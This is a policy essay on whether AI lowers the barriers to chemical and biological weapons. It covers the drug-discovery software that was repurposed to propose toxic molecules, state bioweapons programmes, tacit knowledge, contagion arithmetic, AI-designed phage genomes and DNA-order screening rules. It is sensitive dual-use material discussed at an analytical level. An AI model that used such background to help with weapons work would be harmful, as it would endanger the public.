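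The Convention affects private groups mainly by raising their risk of detection. Police can now act before an attack, and suppliers have a reason to report strange orders. Aum acquired more than 100 tonnes of ingredients before anyone intervened. These controls limit scale more than knowledge, and they are most effective against projects as large as Aum's because big orders for listed chemicals are rare enough for officials to check.

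Controls on chemicals don't provide the kind of protection that guarding fissile material does, because there is no single material that every chemical weapon needs and few civilians use. Governments therefore can't lock up the ingredients without closing down useful industries. A determined state can also cheat. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and investigators found that it went on using chemical weapons for years.

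The legal authority for the American programme that secures high-risk chemical plants lapsed in 2023, and Congress had not restored it when the National Academies published their report. The Academies recommend that Congress restore it and that industry replace hazardous chemicals with safer ones wherever it can. Plant safety matters even without an attack. In 1984, an accident at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released more than 40 tonnes of toxic gas and killed thousands of people.

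### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

In 2022 the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed that AI could propose new poisons quickly. Its software suggests molecules that might become drugs, and normally marks them down if they are likely to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on new technology and weapons, the company's researchers had the software favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, none of which they made. Some were known nerve agents, and others were new compounds predicted to be more toxic.

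Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) presented this as a warning to their own profession in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the paper as a "wake-up call" that turned a thought experiment into a "computational proof". Fabio Urbina, the lead author, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the work felt "a little surreal" because it was so similar to what the company did every day. The team worried that production might not be a very large step further, and that too few people were watching for it.

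Audrey Kurth Cronin replied later that year that the molecules on the list were not yet weapons, because nobody knew whether anyone could make the new compounds, or whether they would be stable and do what the software predicted. She added that drug companies use the same method, and very few of their candidates ever reach production. The comparison is a little unfair, because most drug candidates fail because they are unsafe or don't help patients, and a poison doesn't have to pass those tests. The known nerve agents on the list suggest that the software's predictions were not arbitrary, but her main point still stands, since predicting what a molecule will do is the easiest part of making a weapon.

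It is also unclear how much an attacker would gain from a new poison. Sarin is lethal enough, and Aum's problem was that it could not make and use enough of it. A new molecule might be missing from the lists that customs officers and detectors rely on, but the Chemical Weapons Convention would still cover it, because it applies to any toxic chemical intended as a weapon.

Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed in secret, suggests what a new chemical weapon can do when used on a small scale. In 2018, Russian operatives used one to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former spy living in England. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman died after coming into contact with the discarded container. Doctors and police took time to recognise the poisoning because the agent was new. However, it was a weapon for assassination, and a state had spent years developing it.

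In a later assessment, the National Academies agree that AI and other technologies make it easier to discover new chemical threats, and conclude that with more than 200 million known chemicals, nobody can anticipate every threat. But the federal agencies they consulted said that terrorists tend to misuse familiar industrial chemicals when they get the opportunity. If so, the 40,000 molecules matter more to governments with weapons laboratories than to groups like Aum.

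### Scale rather than novelty

Chemical weapons only partly fit the second step of the argument. Unlike fighter aircraft, they have not grown steadily more complex. The agents that killed people in Halabja, Ghouta and Tokyo all date from the first half of the 20th century, and an attacker does not need anything newer. Based only on the history of cost and complexity, one would expect chemical weapons to have become easier to build, as old technologies usually do.

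Chemical weapons, like nuclear weapons, require an organisation. Killing thousands of people with them has taken tonnes of material, plants to make it and people trained to use it. Unlike the living agents that worried Joy, a chemical does not multiply after its release, so killing more people generally requires making more of it. AI could reduce the number of experts such a project needs, and it might have helped Aum avoid some of its mistakes, but it would not reduce the amount of material required.

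The need for a factory protects much better against attacks on the scale of Halabja than against attacks on the scale of Tokyo. A group satisfied with a few dozen deaths does not need one, and a lack of expertise may well be a larger share of its difficulty.

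## Biological weapons programmes and practical skill

Biological weapons don't require fissile material, and the difficulty of getting it has done the most to limit nuclear weapons. Universities and drug companies also use much of the relevant equipment for ordinary work. Even so, governments with large budgets have struggled to make biological weapons that satisfied them.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the fullest explanation in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015). She finds that biological weapons programmes have been slow and expensive and have rarely achieved what their governments expected, however much they spent, and she attributes this to skill and organisation. Her book compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, and she and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers.

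Her account supports the third step of the argument, but it attributes the difficulty of making biological weapons almost entirely to skill and organisation rather than materials. The argument is therefore more vulnerable to AI for biological weapons than for nuclear weapons, because a chatbot might be able to pass on some skill but can't supply plutonium.

### Where the skill is

Philip Egert, one of the book's reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), uses a controversial bird flu experiment to show how much a written account can leave out. The experiment took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but the published article was only eight pages long.

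Some of the missing knowledge belongs to individuals. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from physics. Soviet scientists reported such good measurements of sapphire crystals that Western colleagues suspected them of fabricating the results. After the Cold War, a visitor from the former Soviet Union showed a British laboratory the technique, which was to grease the thread holding the crystal with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The laboratory then needed about a year of practice to get the same results.

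Both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge could cite this story. The trick can be explained in one sentence, so part of what looked like skill was information that nobody had passed on, much as Götting suspects. But that information alone wasn't enough, because the British also had to see that the result was possible before they would spend a year trying to match it.

Other knowledge is held by teams and organisations, and whether it spreads depends on who talks to whom and whether people can safely admit mistakes. In the Soviet, Iraqi and Aum programmes, staff sometimes faked results to avoid punishment.

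Methods also have to suit local conditions. A Belgian researcher spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning a difficult technique but could not repeat it at home, possibly because the water was different.

Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, recruited leading specialists in civilian biology, who still spent five years learning weapons work from scientists who already did it. Veterans of the American programme, who had started with nobody to teach them, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about 20 years to understand their agents well enough. The comparison suggests that good teaching saves a great deal of time. Recent laboratory trials have begun to test whether AI can provide such teaching.

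The last difficulty is joining the stages of a programme. Research, production, testing and weapon design need different specialists, and work that succeeds at one stage can fail at the next. The American and Soviet programmes both had agents that failed partway through. Somebody also has to explain the scientists' progress to the politicians who fund the programme. General Leslie Groves did this for the Manhattan Project, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the American biological programme suffered from stop-and-go funding because it had nobody in that role.

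### Stepnogorsk

Her best-known example is Stepnogorsk, a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan. According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent the plant detailed protocols and samples. The staff could not produce the weapon from these, so a team from the institute had to work beside them to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Adapting the work to the plant, its staff and local conditions then took three more years of experiments. The effort took five years in all, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Another plant had similar trouble with a smallpox weapon.

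The dates in NTI's *Joint Stock Company "Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center"* roughly agree with this. The plant opened in 1982, core specialists and equipment arrived from the city of Sverdlovsk between 1984 and 1987, and the work was complete by 1988. (In her 2016 reply to reviewers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts completion in the early 1980s, which doesn't fit.)

Stepnogorsk is strong evidence that documents and samples are not enough, because the plant had both, as well as money and trained staff. It is weaker evidence about how long such work must take. The Soviet Union built the plant for industrial production, and Western experts estimated that it could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months, although full production never took place. A factory of that size has problems that a smaller project might avoid, and Soviet secrecy made it harder for institutes to help one another. People who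 had the missing knowledge were also able to pass it on during the visits.

### Four state programmes

The Soviet biological weapons programme was the largest. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates its start to about 1928. At first it used microbes found in nature. Around 1972 the government began a second programme to improve on these with genetic engineering, which Boris Yeltsin ordered to end in 1992. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants working under civilian cover. President Nixon had closed the American programme in November 1969.

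| Programme | Duration | Cost | Organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | More than 50 sites, with little contact between them | Several weapons, but disputed success with genetic engineering |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | About a dozen agencies sharing decisions | Small arsenal that disappointed the military |
| Iraq | About 20 years | More than $80 million in the last five years | About 100 people, with loyalists replacing scientists | No effective weapon |
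| South Africa | 12 years | More than $30 million | A director with almost no oversight | Poisons for assassination |

On these figures, from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the Soviet Union spent 50 times as much as the United States. Inflation probably exaggerates the ratio, because the American spending ended in 1969. The results differed much less than the spending. By the 1960s, she says, the two countries had achieved about the same results, although the Soviets had started some 20 years earlier. Zilinskas describes a faction in the Soviet defence ministry in the late 1960s that thought the programme was not "solving problems".

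Iraq and South Africa failed in almost opposite ways. Iraq started with some competent scientists, though few had worked on anything relevant, and replaced them with people loyal to the ruling party. The government interfered constantly, as it did in the nuclear programme. South Africa's politicians and generals left their programme alone. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, its director, Wouter Basson, used this freedom for personal gain, and a dentist ran one of the facilities because he was loyal to Basson. (A South African court acquitted Basson of fraud and other charges in 2002.)

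She makes this comparison to answer Hymans, who also reviewed the book. He suggests that the Soviet programme did better than Iraq's because it was so large and fragmented that Moscow could not control everyone in it. She replies that the KGB and the Communist Party were present in every Soviet facility, and that South Africa's scientists had real autonomy but achieved little. However, Hymans points out that the South African programme succeeded at its main task, supplying death squads with poisons. If nobody seriously asked it to make a weapon of mass killing, its failure to make one is poor evidence that such weapons are difficult to make.

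Accounts also differ on how much the Soviet Union achieved with genetic engineering. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the work on engineered agents stayed exploratory. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* credits the programme with genetically altered pathogens and sophisticated delivery systems, far beyond any other known programme. Both could be partly right, since the programme could have altered microbes in a laboratory without turning them into finished weapons. The official documents remain secret, and Zilinskas notes that the people who have spoken about the programme worked on the civilian side and were not cleared to know about high-level decisions.

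### The 2001 anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at Fort Detrick, the army's biodefence centre in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case.

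A 2011 report by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. It did not assess the FBI's other evidence or whether Ivins was guilty. Debunking Denialism (2018), a science blog, overstates the report's criticism when it writes that the report strongly criticised the investigation for lacking scientific merit.

If the FBI was right, one person can carry out a deadly biological attack alone. But the person it identified had spent decades in a specialised institution and already had the skills, equipment and materials that an outsider would have to acquire. Egert writes that no "rogue microbiologist" has ever come close to launching a devastating attack, and a death toll of five doesn't contradict him. The case is therefore a stronger reason to monitor insiders than to worry about novices. If the FBI was wrong,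 the letters are much weaker evidence, because nobody knows what skills or help the sender had.

### How much the history can prove

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses about eight factors, including management style, foreign help, political priority and location, to explain how five programmes turned out. A theory with more factors than cases can explain almost any failure. She blames rigid central planning for the Soviet Union's problems and a lack of unified management for America's. A reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, wanted a table comparing every programme on every factor. She replied that the factors interact in complex ways, so a table might oversimplify them. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test.

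Studying more cases would not help much. Open sources suggest that up to 23 states may have had a biological weapons programme at some time, but most of these programmes were small and many were brief.

Hymans's more serious objection is that the book judges programmes by a military standard. Armies want weapons that hit a particular target, have predictable effects and don't endanger their own troops. Somebody who only wants to kill civilians can do without much of this. Hymans therefore infers from the American and Soviet cases that a means of mass killing may be easier to produce than a battlefield weapon. In 1979 a military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing more than 60 people. Hymans thinks that tens of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. Yet the Soviet Union was still years away from a finished anthrax weapon, according to Ben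 Ouagrham-Gormley.

She replies that she counts a weapon as working if it can cause mass casualties when delivered, whether or not generals approve of it. By this definition, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, while Iraq, South Africa and Aum failed. She adds that the Sverdlovsk release was an accident involving an unfinished product.

Her definition is fair to the three smaller programmes, none of which produced even a crude weapon of mass killing. It does not fully answer the point about Sverdlovsk, because an unfinished product can still kill people. But the facility that released the anthrax belonged to a state with decades of experience, so the accident is weak evidence of what a small group could make.

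The Soviet programme was so badly run that Montgomery wonders how it produced anything useful. He concludes that its failures with genetic engineering are not a good test of what the technology could do. A better-run programme might have got much further.

The podcast's host asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley what would happen if the next group had a good manager. She answered that secrecy itself causes much of the bad management. Covert programmes choose people for loyalty, because a disloyal expert could expose everyone. They keep members apart so that nobody can reveal much, which also stops members from learning from one another. Most covert programmes also start with little relevant expertise, so they have more to learn under conditions that make learning harder.

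This is her strongest reply, but secrecy does not always have such effects. The Manhattan Project kept most of its workers ignorant but let its scientists at Los Alamos talk to one another. It could do this because it had a guarded site and government protection, which a private group lacks. A group small enough to share everything would communicate more easily but have fewer skills.

Other scholars who have studied similar cases are more worried. Gregory Koblentz studied the American, Soviet, South African and Iraqi programmes and the obstacles terrorists have faced. He argues in Rorotoko that biological weapons will continue to threaten international security until defences improve.

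### Forty years of warnings

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises de-skilling warnings that go back to the mid-1980s, when American intelligence officials were calling biological weapons easy to produce. Later warnings concerned DNA synthesis, synthetic biology, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI.

She thinks the idea has lasted partly because analysts borrowed their thinking from nuclear weapons. They reasoned that if nuclear weapons are hard to build because the materials are hard to get, a weapon with more accessible materials must be easy. The American programme had also closed long ago, leaving few experts with the authority to correct them. Repetition then reinforced the idea. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), Adalja admits to having presented the standard story in countless lectures, and to never having a satisfactory answer when audiences asked why, if it was so easy,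 no large attack had happened.

Even people who had built biological weapons at first described them as easy to make. Soon after the 2001 anthrax letters, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. "Of course," he said. She then asked him to talk her through the process, and at every stage he thought of something else they would need to know, until he decided that it wasn't so simple. Veterans of the American programme changed their answers in the same way. Her questions may have led them to do so, and a list of requirements does not show how hard each is to meet. Still, the experts had clearly not given their first answers much thought.

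Past false alarms are a good reason to doubt the next warning, but they don't prove it false. Some de-skilling has taken place. Biologists now buy kits for tasks that once required more specialised knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the kits create new problems that users need expertise to solve, but the kits still save time overall. Technology could have steadily lowered the barrier for 40 years even though every warning exaggerated the size of the drop.

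She accepts that new tools may help and says analysts should ask how much, whether half a percent, 10% or not at all. She agrees that even 10% would be a lot. She would worry more about a technology that made living agents behave predictably, because their unpredictability is a difficulty that nuclear and chemical weapons don't pose.

Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, agrees that analysts have often overlooked tacit knowledge. She cites a National Academies report of March 2025, which found that AI tools for biology do not necessarily make it easier to move from computer to laboratory. But she thinks the barrier posed by tacit knowledge could erode without anyone intending it, both through AI-assisted training and because biologists are trying to automate and standardise their work for good reasons, such as safety and reliability.

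### What she would have governments do

If skill and organisation are the main barriers, governments should try to disrupt both. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports export controls because they force a covert programme to buy from many suppliers. Its equipment may then not fit together, and its staff have to solve problems that expose the gaps in their knowledge. This benefit is less obvious than keeping equipment away from the programme. She wants more help for countries whose controls are weak or missing.

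She also wants the Biological Weapons Convention to have on-site inspections, which it has lacked since countries signed it in 1972. Inspections could set a programme back even if they caught no one. In Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum, the mere prospect of a visit from inspectors or the police led people to stop work, move equipment or destroy material. A programme loses some of its unwritten knowledge with each interruption.

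The Soviet Union signed the treaty while starting its second and larger biological weapons programme, whose full size became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the treaty helped by driving programmes underground, because secrecy made their science worse. That is plausible, but nobody can say how well the Soviet programme would have done without secrecy.

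After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not go to work for other countries. She supported this policy at first, but her theory and interviews later persuaded her that, where the important knowledge belonged to a team, the payments were preserving that knowledge. She concluded that in those institutes it would have been safer to encourage people to move to other fields.

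She also wants officials to stop describing biological weapons as easy to make. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern. Pandora Report's *Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Bioweapons Proliferation* summarises her argument that biodefence spending since 2001 has also made the weapons look more attractive.

Montgomery argued that governments shouldn't let their enemies waste time and money on weapons that won't work, because American intelligence has a poor record of judging biological programmes and what is impossible for one group may be possible for another. These reasons also limit what anyone can conclude from past failures, including the ones in her book.

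She opposes regulation as the first response to AI, though she does not call the technology harmless. Rules based on worst cases, she argues, can hold back medicine without stopping a weapons programme. She would rather have bodies such as the National Academies study what scientists can and can't do with AI in real laboratories, and base any rules on the findings. Such studies would be a better guide than speculation, but they would mostly cover trained people doing legitimate work, and AI systems may improve faster than researchers can report their results.

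## Why contagious agents may not fit the pattern

Nuclear and chemical weapons do harm roughly in proportion to how much their makers produce. Anthrax is similar because it rarely passes from person to person, so it harms almost only the people exposed to it directly. But anyone who catches a contagious agent can pass it on, so the number of victims need not depend on whether its makers had a factory or how large it was.

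Contagious agents are the most serious counterexample to the second step of the argument, that catastrophic weapons share the trend towards complexity and heavy industry. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Their top concern was biology that could start a pandemic. Seven in ten thought that AI had already meaningfully raised the chance of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years.

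### The arithmetic of contagion

Epidemiologists measure contagion with the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. One example is a hypothetical disease in a population of one million, where nobody is immune or changes their behaviour.

If the reproduction number is 0.8, ten initial cases lead to eight more, then about six, and so on until the outbreak dies out. The total number of cases is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 50. A thousand initial cases would lead to about 5,000. The disease spreads, but the harm is still proportional to the number of people infected at the start.

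If the reproduction number is 2, ten cases lead to 20 more, then 40, and growth slows only when the disease begins to run out of people to infect. In the standard model, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease is *z* = 1 − e^(−*rz*), where *r* is the reproduction number. For *r* = 2, *z* is about 80%. The equation omits the number of first cases because it has almost no effect on *z* when it is small compared with the population.

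| Reproduction number | Total infected, starting from 10 | Total infected, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (does not spread) | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 50 | About 5,000 |
| 2 | About 800,000 | About 800,000 |

With a reproduction number of 2, starting with a hundred times as many cases only saves time, because a smaller outbreak grows more than a hundredfold in seven rounds of doubling.

Real epidemics are less simple because people avoid one another, governments order closures and researchers develop vaccines, all of which lower the reproduction number. In this example, preventing more than half of infections would bring it below 1 and end the outbreak. The scale of the harm therefore depends heavily on how well a society responds, which a weapon's maker doesn't control.

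Contagious diseases have killed millions of people without any industry behind them. Transformer cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs between 1519 and 1520, after Europeans brought it to the Americas.

Contagion only removes the need for quantity, though. Anyone who wanted to use a contagious agent would still have to obtain one that worked, and would still face the problems of skill and organisation that held back state programmes. It is unclear whether those problems would be enough of a barrier without the need for a large plant.

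### Biotechnology has become cheaper

Unlike fighter aircraft, which became more expensive as they improved, the tools of biology have become much cheaper. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of reading a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The cost fell by a factor of roughly 180,000, halving about every 14 months.

The price of writing DNA has fallen less, from roughly $10 per letter of genetic code for a made-to-order gene around 2000 to less than 10 cents by the late 2010s. Some kinds of analysis have become almost free. Before 2020, according to Transformer, working out the shape of one protein could take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins.

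Much of this infrastructure is now available as a service. Researchers order DNA from specialist companies instead of making it, and "cloud laboratories" let customers send experiments to robots, although many tasks are still too complex to automate fully. As with drone parts, a small group can buy what it could not make itself, so the infrastructure is a barrier only if the companies that own it check who their customers are.

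The best-known example of what can be done with purchased DNA is the recreation of horsepox, an extinct virus related to smallpox, which a Canadian team announced in 2017. David Evans of the University of Alberta led the work, and an American company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, funded it as a possible step towards a new smallpox vaccine. Evans and his co-author Ryan Noyce worked in the university's medical microbiology department and its virology institute, and they already had a laboratory, salaries and years of experience. The DNA cost about $100,000, but that figure is a poor guide to what the same project would cost people without those resources.

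The publication started a dispute about whether the team should have done the work. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz (2018) judged the scientific case for a horsepox-based vaccine weak and the business case even weaker. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) argued that the work had made smallpox technically easier to make and that the claimed benefits did not justify this. He called for more transparency and stronger oversight of research that raises pandemic risk.

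The virologist Volker Thiel disagreed. He called the worry about smallpox valid but concluded in *Synthetic viruses* (2018) that the publication had not greatly changed the likelihood of the disease's return. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans accepted that their work mattered to the agencies responsible for keeping smallpox eradicated. ("Dual use" research can serve both helpful and harmful purposes.) Inglesby and Thiel were mainly arguing about how much one article had added to what specialists could already do, so neither view settles what non-specialists could do.

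### Cheap inputs and capable teams

Sceptics disputed the claim that cheap DNA would make weapons easy to build well before the horsepox work. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, list several "myths" about synthetic biology, a field that tries to make living things as easy to engineer as machines. The first is that the field is de-skilling biology and so making it easier for terrorists to exploit.

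They trace the idea to the field's founders. While seeking money and political support for synthetic biology, Drew Endy predicted that it would probably be impossible to control who had the technology. Rob Carlson called the proliferation of skills "inevitable". Both promoted the technology while warning about it, and the promotion and the warning depended on the same claim about how easy it would become.

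*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes the awkward position this created. If biology still depends on tacit knowledge, outsiders can do little with it and the security threat is smaller, but synthetic biology has not become the engineering discipline its founders promised. If it has become one, outsiders may gain more from it and the threat grows. The paper also notes that the more extreme the claims for synthetic biology, the greater the security concerns.

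Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris think that a group with cheap DNA would still need experienced people who could work together. The case of Aum Shinrikyo supports this view, because the group could afford almost any input and its biological programme still produced nothing that worked. But the three are more convincing on why people exaggerated de-skilling than on how much of it has happened. Endy and Carlson had an interest in making biology sound easy, but they could still have been right about the direction of change.

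Cheap inputs can also help create a capable team over time, because people can afford to practice and make mistakes. Far more people have trained in civilian biology since 2014 for this reason, and nearly all of them do useful work.

People who are sceptical about de-skilling can still be concerned about AI. Filippa Lentzos, one of the three, later co-wrote the 2022 warning about software that proposed toxic molecules. In August 2026 she told Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, that the challenge was to connect existing rules on laboratories and pathogens to the new ability to design biology on a computer.

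### The viruses that AI designed

She was responding to a study that *Science* had published that month. A team led by Brian Hie, of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, had used two genome language models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text.

The models produced thousands of candidates, and the researchers selected nearly 300. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that they built 285 of these, and that 16, or about one in 18, became working viruses that reproduced and killed bacteria. Some killed *E. coli* faster than phiX174, a natural phage that scientists have studied for decades, and a mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to phiX174.

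Biologists had designed individual genes and proteins before. A whole genome is harder because its parts have to work together and, according to Scientific American, a single mutation can make it nonviable. This is the same kind of complexity as in a fighter aircraft, and AI handled it, at least in a very small genome. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* says in the abstract of its first version, released in September 2025, that nobody had previously tested such models at the scale of a whole genome.

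People disagree about how much the AI invented. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a blogger with an academic background in phages, thinks the novelty has been overstated. The post compares the work to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, then giving it that poem's opening lines and asking for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross. A model that knows the poem could respond with a slightly altered *Ancient Mariner* even if it couldn't write poetry.

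An early review on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on unpublished papers, made a related criticism. The reviewer admired the laboratory work but wanted an explicit comparison with simpler methods. Sixteen successes out of 285 would be impressive if simpler ways of altering a known phage nearly always failed, but much less so if they worked about as often.

The designed viruses were more than 90% similar to known phages, which supports eukaryote's point. But phiX174 has about 5,400 letters of genetic code, so even a virus that is 95% identical to it differs in a few hundred places, and those changes have to be compatible. The result with resistant bacteria also suggests that the differences mattered, because a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do the same, according to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society. The designed viruses are probably more fairly described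 as "new variants of a known virus" than as "new viruses", but designing variants that work is still an achievement.

Designing these phages is still far from designing a virus that could cause a pandemic. Phages don't infect people, and these were dangerous only to *E. coli*. The researchers also kept viruses that infect plants and animals out of the models' training data. Researchers can test hundreds of designs on a dish of bacteria without the failures doing any harm, but no laboratory test can establish how well a virus would spread through a human population. CAS adds that, as genomes get longer, the number of designs that researchers must build and test rises much faster than the cost of computing.

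The work also provides very little evidence about what novices could do, because experts ran the models, chose among the candidates and did the experiments. If the method eventually extends to more complex viruses, skilled researchers and well-funded states are likely to benefit first.

Nobody knows how quickly that could happen. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that it isn't clear how training data translate into what a model can do, or whether a model that showed the first signs of being able to design viruses would be fully able to do so within a year. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, urges great caution in extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life. He and his colleagues propose restricting access to the most sensitive training data, much as high-security laboratories restrict access to dangerous pathogens. Even eukaryote, who thinks the achievement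 is smaller than it sounds, wants this line of research to stop.

### Why are biological attacks so rare?

*To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, by Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, points out that the anthrax letters of 2001 are the only bioterrorist attack since the 1980s to have killed anyone. If biological weapons were becoming easy to make, one might expect more people to have used them. Olvera put this puzzle to biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience.

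One possible reason is that the weapons are hard to make, but specialists disagree about how hard. Two of them gave Olvera estimates of how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse viral genomes. One estimated thousands, possibly tens of thousands, and the other estimated 40 to 70 people in universities.

Olvera's other explanation is that contagious agents are bad weapons. Users can't aim a virus or control the timing of its spread. A government that vaccinated its own people first would reveal its plan. Like Bajema and Zarka, Olvera thinks that people who want to cause harm will usually find a conventional weapon more practical. She adds that AI also helps people plan conventional attacks and cyberattacks, so it may not make biological weapons any more attractive by comparison.

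A virus can't be aimed, which explains the restraint of armies and of groups with a political cause, but the people Amodei and Rees worry about would not mind. Such people are very rare, but a virus's poor military usefulness offers little protection against them.

The last explanation is that hardly anyone wants to do it. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. He answered that most people are "busy" and don't want to commit it.

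All three explanations are probably true to some degree, but we can't tell from the historical record how much each contributes. The number of successful attacks is the number of people with the motive, multiplied by the share of them who choose a biological weapon and the share of those who succeed. We see only the product. For example, three imaginary worlds with different values for these factors could each lead us to expect one successful attack.

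| Main reason attacks are rare | Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Expected attacks | If success became ten times as likely, up to certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty: 100 people want to attack and all try | 100 | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Poor usefulness: 100 people want to attack, but 99 choose another weapon | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Lack of motive: only one person wants to attack | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

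Technical help would be disastrous in the first world and make no difference in the other two. A record of one attack fits all three equally well, so we can't use it to determine which is closest to ours. It also gives only a rough estimate of the overall rate, since the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of attacks runs from about 0.03 to 5.6.

Counting failed attempts would help to tell the explanations apart, because the first world should contain 99 of them. But failures are easy to miss. The Japanese police missed Aum's biological attacks, and a group that gave up halfway might leave no public trace.

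AI companies may now be collecting some of the missing evidence, because they can see what people ask their models to do. Bettelheim and Owens report that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses for study. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that research with possible military uses was under way and had links to "state actors of concern", not as a sign of an imminent threat. It also said that intent is difficult to determine, so the cases can't all be counted as attempted attacks.

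The blog post *Guess I was wrong about AIxBio risks* describes a change of position since the phage study. Its writer used to explain the lack of attacks by competence, convenience and cost, since few would-be terrorists would spend eight years at university first. The people who did the phage work had spent those years at university, so the study is a weak reason to abandon that explanation, though a better reason to doubt that it will hold indefinitely.

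### Screening DNA orders

Governments can add barriers to attacks without knowing why attacks are rare. The barrier with the widest support is screening, in which companies that sell made-to-order DNA check each order for dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. The shift from making DNA to buying it made biotechnology cheap, and it also means that researchers' orders pass through companies that can check them.

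Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and companies began developing screening software in the middle of that decade. The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010, as a voluntary "best practice" (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). A 2024 framework from the Biden administration would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within about three months.

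The replacement policy arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the laboratory machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

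It does not bind buyers who take no federal money. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law article, cites estimates that federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. A rule for everyone would need an act of Congress. Bipartisan bills are before the Senate and the House, but any not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. One of them, from the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen, with audits to check that the screening works, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

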